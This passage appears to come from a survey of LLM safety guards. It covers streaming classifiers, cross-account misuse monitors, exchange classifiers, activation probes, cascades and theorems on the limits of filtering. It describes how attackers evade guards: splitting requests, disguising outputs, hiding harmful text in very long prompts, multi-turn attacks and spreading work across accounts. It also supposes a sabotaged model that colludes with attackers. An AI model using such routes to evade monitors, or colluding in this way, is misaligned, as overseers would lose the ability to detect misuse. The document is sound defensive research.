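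The guard could instead reread the whole response each time a new piece arrives. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a test in which an ordinary guard reread the accumulated response after every 32 tokens. For a 1,024-token response, the guard would read 16,896 tokens in total, or 16.5 times the length of the response. The Qwen team therefore also built a streaming version that gives a verdict on each token without reprocessing earlier ones, so its running time grows almost in proportion to the length of the response.

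To train this version, the Qwen team had to decide where each unsafe response first became unsafe. It combined two tests:

1. Several language models continued the response from a given token. The token passed this test if another guard judged at least 85% of the continuations unsafe or controversial.
2. A large language model judged only the text up to that token, without predicting what would follow.

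The team labelled the response unsafe from the first token that met both conditions. The second condition was necessary because a language model may continue a harmless opening in a harmful way, which would make the opening look more harmful than it is.

Judging unfinished text lowered the streaming guard's F1 by about two points on average. On English responses, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 81.8%, compared with 83.7% for the ordinary guard of the same size. In 813 responses where people had marked the first unsafe sentence, the streaming guard's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. It did less well on 569 samples that included the model's reasoning before the answer, detecting unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. Some products don't check this reasoning at all. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* states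 that Bedrock's guards don't cover it.

A streaming guard has many chances to make a mistake. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares streaming guards by counting a response as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point, so false positives can accumulate over a long response, as they do over many windows. The Qwen team reduced this risk by requiring two consecutive tokens to trigger the guard.

### Requests spread over sessions and accounts

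Even a guard that reads a whole conversation usually has no memory of it when the user starts another. *Magnet* identifies this as the main weakness of current misuse detection. It recommends that operators track what a user has gradually enabled the system to produce, instead of trying to infer the user's intentions from each conversation.

To check a user's sessions together, the operator has to know which ones belong to that user. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges that its defence depends on a stable identifier, such as an account, and that a determined user could switch between accounts. It suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts harder to get. These checks would also burden honest users. Account-level action can still help. Anthropic disrupted a spying campaign partly by identifying and banning the accounts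 involved.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tried to connect related requests without knowing who sent them. Their monitor works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each request using only its own conversation.
2. A second program converts the conversation into an embedding and assigns it to a cluster of similar ones from all users.
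3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations.
4. If a new request is suspicious enough, or the cluster has gathered enough moderate signals, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

The last step is expensive but rare, so the delay for about 99% of requests stayed close to that of an ordinary monitor.

The researchers tested the new monitor on harmful cybersecurity projects whose parts were spread over separate accounts and mixed with harmless conversations. They counted a project as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87% of projects and refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% of projects and refused something in 2.7% of harmless conversations. With a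 hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of projects and the ordinary one 55%, and each refused something in about 1.5% of harmless conversations.

Connecting accounts therefore helps, but it helps less as harmless traffic grows, and on a real service harmful conversations are probably much rarer than one in a hundred. A false positive rate of 1.5% would also interrupt about 15,000 of every million harmless conversations. Brown and colleagues state that their monitor does not solve the problem. It depends on a project's parts being similar enough to end up in the same cluster. An operator can also compare only the requests that reach its own service, so no single operator has all the parts of a project divided between several companies' models.

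## Can the guard read what the model itself reads?

An operator can remove most view mismatches by changing where the guard gets its input. An exchange classifier receives the prompt and the response together. An activation probe uses numbers that the protected model computes from its own tokens, so it needs no separate copy of the text, much like a network inspector that runs on the host after reassembly.

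### Judging a prompt and its response together

Suppose a teacher asks the school kitchen's assistant whether a child with a peanut allergy may have the peanut biscuits. Answering "Yes, go ahead" would be dangerous. If another teacher asks about oat biscuits, the same answer is fine.

An input guard should pass the peanut question, because asking it is harmless, and an output guard should pass "Yes, go ahead", because people say it all the time. The two guards therefore pass an exchange that is dangerous as a whole. By the same-view argument, more training can't help, because each guard reads only half of the exchange.

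Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, judged prompts and responses separately. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what Claude may help with. It reports that they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Testers later got past them by scattering a harmful request across the input, or by disguising the response so that it made sense only alongside the prompt.

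Such attacks also make the protected model less capable. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

Their exchange classifier first judges the prompt. As the model writes its response, the classifier judges each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and the response so far. Saving the computations for earlier tokens keeps the compute manageable. The researchers needed no special training method, because their ordinary input classifier, based on the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, also worked well on whole exchanges. It took 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair of classifiers, in which a smaller model had judged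 the responses.

An exchange classifier reads both the prompt and the response, but it still has its own tokenizer and context window. A long document can exceed its limit, and its tokenizer can turn unusual characters into different tokens from those the main model reads.

### What a linear probe computes

Activations are the numbers that a model's layers compute for each token, such as the hidden states that kNNGuard compares. The model normally discards them after predicting the next token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. If the activations at one token are a₁ to a_d, the probe's score is

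s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b,

where b is a constant. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability, and the probe raises a flag if the probability is above a threshold.

For example, if three activations are 0.2, 1.5 and −0.4, their weights are 1, 2 and 0.5, and b is −1, the score is 0.2 + 3 − 0.2 − 1 = 2, which gives a probability of 88%.

Real probes use far more activations but still need little computation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. A probe that uses all of them needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many, because it has to process the text from scratch.

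The probe's input depends on the model view, m(x). If the application cuts a document, drops a message or normalizes a character before the model receives the text, the activations reflect that change. They also reflect the system prompt and tool results, without a developer having to tag them. But the probe covers only the current request, so it can't connect requests from different accounts.

Training a probe to judge unfinished responses raises a difficulty, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless words, and only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% on the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes:

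1. They averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd token could not trigger a flag.
2. They gave most weight in training to the tokens with the highest scores. The harmless opening then counts for little, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts for a lot. This suits a guard that stops the response at the first flag.

Each change made the probe better at detecting attacks, and the two together worked best. The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier systems. When its thresholds were set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary public chats, it missed about 1.4% of successful attacks. It outperformed the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost matched the larger one, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless science requests.

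Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two separate classifiers. The larger classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's, so the probe apparently picks up different signs of harm.

### How a cascade saves computation

A cascade uses a cheap first stage on every request and sends only the suspicious ones to a more expensive guard. If the first stage costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and the first stage escalates a share e of requests, the average cost per request is

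c₁ + e × c₂.

Suppose the second guard costs 50% as much as a call to the protected model. Running it on every request would add 50% to the cost. If the first stage escalates only 5% of requests, the second guard adds an average of 2.5%, plus the cost of the first stage. If the first stage is a probe, the total stays close to 2.5%. If it is a small separate classifier that costs 10% as much as a model call, the total rises to 12.5%.

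The same formula fits Anthropic's figures. The smaller of the two classifiers described earlier uses 0.33 times as much compute as the larger one and escalates 10% of traffic to it, so the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the larger one's compute. In the later version, a probe replaced the smaller classifier and escalated 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the average to about 0.055. This is nearly an eightfold reduction, which matches the one that Cunningham and colleagues report.

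A cascade can refuse fewer harmless requests than its first stage flags, because a flag only triggers a second check. But it also misses every harmful request that the first stage doesn't flag. If the first stage flags 95% of harmful requests and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests.

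The saving also depends on the traffic. If a service for biologists had to escalate half its requests, the second stage in the example would add 25% of a model call instead of 2.5%. Escalated requests may take longer even if the average delay hardly changes.

### Testing Anthropic's combined system

The final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ runs a probe on every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, an exchange classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%.

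Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if its answers to more than five of the questions were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table compares the four systems they tested. Costs are relative to the first, a rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

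| System | Relative cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

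The clearest result is the reduction in computation. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, a small fraction of what the first generation added. Part of the reduction comes from an updated second-stage classifier and faster software, which cut the exchange classifier's computation to about a third even without cascades and probes.

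The evidence on security is weaker, because the testers found so few high-risk jailbreaks. If every attempt had had the same chance of success against the first and last systems, luck alone would have favoured the last one at least this strongly about 15% of the time. The same calculation for the first system and the single exchange classifier gives about 25%. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the protected model, the payment rules and half the questions between some rounds.

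Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a jailbreak that produced sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Paid testers had found none for the two-classifier cascade either, but experts outside the payment programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Such a jailbreak may therefore exist for the final system too, although the testing shows that it is hard to find.

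The refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, which had added 0.38% to the refusal rate. The drop from the rebuilt version in the table is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

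### When a probe trained on short prompts meets long ones

Cunningham and colleagues cut the exchanges in their probe experiments at 20,000 tokens, so those results don't show how well a probe works on very long inputs. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested long inputs with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, none of which were long. To make long test prompts, they added large amounts of program code to short harmful requests. Harmless test prompts made the same way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

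All the probes read activations from the same layer of the same model. They differed mainly in how they combined the scores of individual tokens:

- The linear probe averaged them equally.
- The attention probe learned to give some tokens more weight, using the softmax function described earlier. It also passed the activations through a small neural network first.
- The rolling attention probe computed such a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and kept the highest.
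- The maximum probe in the table was an attention probe that, in use, kept only the highest-scoring tokens.

The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to act as a guard, and an attention probe that the researchers trained on long prompts.

| Guard | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
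| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Maximum probe | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe missed almost every long attack, even though it had access to activations from the entire prompt. The rolling attention probe found evidence of these attacks in activations from the same layer. A guard that reads what the model reads therefore has access to the evidence, but may still give it too little weight.

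Averaging token scores can hide an attack in a long prompt. Suppose each token in a 100-token harmful request scores 5 and each harmless token scores −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average is 2, which is clearly suspicious. In a 900,000-token prompt, it is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The highest average over any ten tokens is 5 in both cases.

Taking the highest score lets false alarms accumulate, as checking many windows does. The maximum probe caught every long attack but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The rolling attention probe balanced detection and false alarms much better.

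Training on long prompts also fixed the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. On other tasks, where the training and test texts came from the same source, ordinary attention probes were among the best. How a probe combines scores therefore matters most when its inputs differ from its training data.

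Kramár and colleagues also tested a linear probe with a running average, in which recent tokens count most. It missed only 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. Anthropic's probe also uses a running average. It may do better, because Anthropic trains it differently and uses activations from every layer, but Anthropic's published tests don't include prompts this long.

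A text guard can have the same weakness. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model than Flash, acted as a guard, it missed 55% of the long attacks and 11% of the short ones.

Google's researchers also built a cascade, in which the rolling attention probe passes prompts with very low scores, blocks those with very high scores, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, never refuses a request without a second check. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the cascade had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. That rate counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The cascade costs less than Flash alone, but the uncertainty in the error rates was large, so its lower error rate than Flash may not reflect a real difference.

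### Access, retraining and errors

A probe requires access to the protected model's internals. The company that runs a model has this access, and so does anyone who runs a freely downloadable one. A business that uses Claude or Gemini through an online service receives only text, so it has to rely on the supplier's probes or add its own text guard. An exchange classifier works with or without access to the internals.

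A probe's weights also work with only one model, because another model represents the same text with different numbers. An operator that replaces the model has to train a new probe but can keep a text guard. Training need not take much data. Google used a few thousand short examples, and Cunningham and colleagues found that using more than about a quarter of their training data did not improve their probe. Repeating 1,736 hours of testing for every new model would be much more work.

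Probes can be wrong even on short inputs. The Gemini results give reason for caution about Anthropic's plausible argument that an attacker can trick a model's final output more easily than its internal representations. When Kramár and colleagues had another model rewrite harmful requests in a less direct form, the rolling attention probe missed 42% of them, twice the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed as a text guard. The probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash. Its training data included only 41 such attacks, so more examples might help. The researchers state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

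Ordinary software bugs can also stop a guard from reading what the model reads. Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that bugs in the surrounding system could let harmful requests through as effectively as a jailbreak. They recommend testing the complete system, since even a perfect classifier can't protect the model if the application doesn't run it correctly.

### Probes in current products

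Google has added probes to public versions of Gemini to detect cyberattack requests, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed this work. OpenAI added "activation classifiers" to its GPT-5.6 safeguards against cyber abuse. For the more capable Astra, it also improved how the safeguards handle context from several conversations, which a probe on a single request cannot provide.

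When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This rate can't be compared directly with the 0.05% refusal rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because it is measured per session, not per request, and the newer safeguards cover more subjects. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers what the safeguards block but not whether they use probes. Anthropic widened its safety margin for cybersecurity because the model had become more capable.

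## Are there limits that no filter can overcome?

Removing every view mismatch does not guarantee a perfect guard. Since 2023, researchers have proved that certain kinds of guards must make mistakes, however good their design and training. Unlike the same-view argument, these theorems hold even when the guard receives every word. They depend on assumptions about the policy, the protected model and the guard's computing power, and real systems meet some of these much better than others.

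### Policies that no program can apply exactly

Suppose the school kitchen's assistant writes small programs that order food, and the guard has to block any program that would ever order peanuts. One program runs a long calculation and orders peanuts only if the calculation finishes. The guard can't rule this out by running the program, because however long it waits, the calculation may still finish later. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes.

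Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to any question about a program's behaviour, except trivial ones that have the same answer for every program. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies the theorem to guards. A policy that judges programs by what they do is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right verdict on every program.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give an exact condition for when a perfect guard can exist, meaning one that blocks every forbidden text and no permitted ones. If the protected model can produce any finite text, such a guard can exist only for decidable policies. For an undecidable policy, every guard, however large, misclassifies infinitely many texts, and one that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

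Many policies are decidable. A guard can enforce a list of banned phrases perfectly, and it can judge a program by running it if the program is certain to stop within a known number of steps. For instructions in ordinary language, Amer and colleagues prove undecidability only for an imaginary reader who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They state that the result is "not a theorem about persuasion".

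Real models also have a maximum output length, so the number of possible outputs is finite. A table with the right verdict for each would be a perfect guard. But for answers of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the table would need 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries, so it could not be built. A smaller perfect guard may exist for a particular system, and the theorem does not show that it would need a lot of computing resources. However, Glukhov and colleagues point to malware detection as evidence that judging programs by their behaviour is hard in practice too.

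A guard can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed pattern of traffic, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden output and blocks permitted ones as rarely as the operator likes. But they give no general method for building it, and attackers don't follow a fixed pattern. If one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker and 1% of those requests succeed, one request in a million causes harm, even if the guard's average error on ordinary traffic is tiny.

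### Guards that read only the output

Glukhov and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a guard on outputs of limited length must permit every output or none. The proof assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user chooses, that the guard checks only the answer and has no information about which codes the user can reverse, and that the policy forbids coded versions of forbidden texts. Any text the guard might permit could then be the coded form of one it should block.

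The theorem sets a severe standard, under which even a biscuit recipe must be forbidden because it could conceivably be a coded message. A guard that estimated probabilities would pass the recipe and nearly always be right. The theorem therefore rules out certainty based on the output alone, but a low error rate is still possible.

The assumption about the model has become more realistic. In 2023, the researchers noted that models often made mistakes in such rewriting, though code-execution tools could help. The peer-reviewed version, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), describes GPT-4 as already impressive at it. An operator can more easily avoid the assumption about the guard by using an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt and response together. The researchers acknowledged in the 2023 paper that their theorem does not cover such guards.

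### Harmless pieces that combine

In the cookbook example, one guard received both pages. But a user can ask for a biscuit recipe in one conversation and a way to grind peanuts into flour in another. Each answer is harmless on its own, and the user can combine them without further help. Glukhov and colleagues argue that no method that judges texts separately can prevent this in general, even if it judges each text perfectly.

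However, the user has to know which pieces to request and how they fit together. For example, every harmful text consists of harmless letters, but a user who knows their order already has the text. How much a model helps therefore depends on whether the difficult knowledge is in the pieces or in their arrangement, and the researchers recommend assessing this case by case.

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) calculate how the risk accumulates across answers. They define leakage as how much more confident the model's answers make someone in a forbidden conclusion. If each answer leaks at most ε on average, k answers leak at most kε plus a term for dependencies between the answers, which is zero under certain independence conditions.

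To keep the total below a limit, an operator therefore has to allow less leakage per answer as the number of questions grows. One way is to withhold answers at random and give a real one with probability

t = min(ε/ℓ, 1),

where ℓ is the most that any single answer could leak on average. Suppose ℓ is 0.5, the limit for all answers together is also 0.5, and the dependency term is zero. If a user may ask only one question, the model can always answer it. If a user may ask 100, ε falls to 0.005 and the model can answer only 1% of the time. The study also proves a more general bound: any method with this kind of guarantee limits what honest users can learn when their questions overlap with the forbidden subject.

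### Guards with less computing power than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts the model will answer, such that no guard running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. A guard that blocked both would also block honest users.

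The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to create but take at least a set number of sequential steps to solve, even with many processors. Cryptographers believe that such puzzles exist but have not proved it. A quantum computer could break the original kind, from 1996, but newer ones rely on a problem that may withstand quantum computers. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

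The researchers designed the theorem's model for the proof. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), the notes of a lecture by Greg Gluch, one of the theorem's authors, explains that the result does not show that an honestly trained model has this weakness. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside party's filter must work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This is a good argument against a regulator relying on a filter around a model it cannot inspect, but the result is less worrying for a company that trains and guards its own model.

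The required gap in computing power is also larger than it sounds. If the model takes about t steps, the formal theorem covers only guards that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is an unspecified number between 0 and 1. For example, if ε is 0.5 and the model takes a trillion steps, the theorem covers guards that take far fewer than a million. A guard with a hundredth of the model's computation would take ten billion steps, so the theorem would not apply to it.

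To show that their assumption is realistic, Ball and colleagues compare the number of parameters in Llama Guard 4 with the much larger number in models such as GPT-5. But solving the puzzles depends on how many steps a model can take in sequence, which is different from how many parameters it has. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning takes many more sequential steps than a guard of equal size that gives its verdict at once. Letting the guard reason for longer may therefore narrow the gap in sequential steps more than using a bigger guard would.

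The main theorem does not rule out a guard as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues think such a guard would make little sense, because the operator could use it instead of the untrusted model and would need it to be aligned too. They raise the first of these objections against a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in which AI systems that explain the world without pursuing goals would supervise those that act. These objections are practical, though, and an operator could still benefit from a second capable model if attackers found it hard to mislead both.

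Two further theorems cover guards with any practical amount of computing power, including guards stronger than the model. In both theorems, the model has encryption keys that let it cooperate with attackers. This could describe a sabotaged model, but it is a poor description of one that merely makes mistakes.

### Harm that is too hard to measure

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for guards that receive both the prompt and the response. Again assuming that time-lock puzzles exist, they show that some models can produce harmful outputs that no efficient guard can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the guard has more computing power than the model.

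The theorem applies only when measuring harm takes more computation than the guard can perform. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that if the measure were computable, it would itself be a filter. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that certain clients be excluded. Someone might recognise the harm only after following the plan. A recipe that lists peanuts is different because the harmful ingredient is in the text, and the theorem gives no reason to think an output guard must miss it.

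Accounts of this work often go further than the proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concludes that "there's always going to be a way to break through", but the theorems establish this only for certain models and guards. The 2026 paper's conclusion that safety needs at least as much computation as capability does not follow from the theorems either. They show that guards much weaker than the model fail for some models, but not how well a guard with, say, a tenth of a real model's computation would do.

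### Which replies escape which theorems

Operators have several ways to respond, and none of them escapes every result.

| Measure | Results it escapes | Results that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Judging prompt and response together | The output-only result, and the result on weak prompt guards when the response is openly harmful | Undecidability, composition, harm that is too hard to measure |
| Blocking a fixed list of actions | All of them, if the harm requires a listed action | All of them, if the harm is in the text itself |
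| Limits on each account | Composition within one account | Composition across accounts, and every result about a single prompt or output |
| Judgement built into the model | The output-only result and the result on weak prompt guards, which concern external guards | Undecidability, composition, harm that is too hard to measure |

Restricting actions gives the strongest guarantee. If the kitchen's assistant orders food through a tool, a monitor can stop each order that contains peanuts. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be exact, although no guard can predict from a program's text whether it will ever place such an order. The monitor doesn't need to predict this because it acts only when the order arrives. The guarantee holds only if the operator can list the harmful actions and the monitor can observe and stop every one. If the assistant instead gives a cook a written recipe,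 the monitor has to judge text and has the same limits as a guard.

*The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues that even a small remaining risk is unacceptable for financial transactions, medical decisions or infrastructure, and contrasts it with zero risk "by construction". Limits on actions can achieve zero risk only for the actions they cover. Glukhov and colleagues similarly suggest access controls, which confine material from untrusted users and sources without having to judge its meaning. An operator could go further and allow only approved prompts and answers, but the model would then be little more than a large lookup table.

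The leakage calculation helps explain why account limits are useful. In the earlier example, limiting a person to 10 questions instead of 100 would let the model answer 10% of the time instead of 1%. But the calculation has to count every question the person asks, including those asked from other accounts or to other companies' models. Monitors that connect related requests across accounts can find only some of these questions.

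Ball and colleagues favour building judgement into the model, which can use all its computing power to recognise a harmful request. An activation probe gets some of the same benefit with little extra computation. The theorems about external filters do not cover probes, but that does not prove that a probe will work.

Built-in judgement also has limits. Wolf et al. (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove within a theoretical framework that if a model has any chance of behaving in an undesired way, some prompts can bring that behaviour out. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that training often makes harmful answers less likely without making them impossible, so a limited filter may still let some through. In their tests, more filtering reduced the rate of harmful answers,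 but the rate levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence for a lower limit, because they identified harmful answers by keyword and may have counted some harmless ones.

An imperfect guard can still make attacks rarer and harder, and none of the theorems sets a minimum success rate for attacks on an ordinary deployed model. Amer and colleagues recommend setting a maximum error rate for a stated pattern of use and type of attacker, instead of requiring that a system "never" produce some kind of harmful text. An operator can test whether a guard stays below that maximum.
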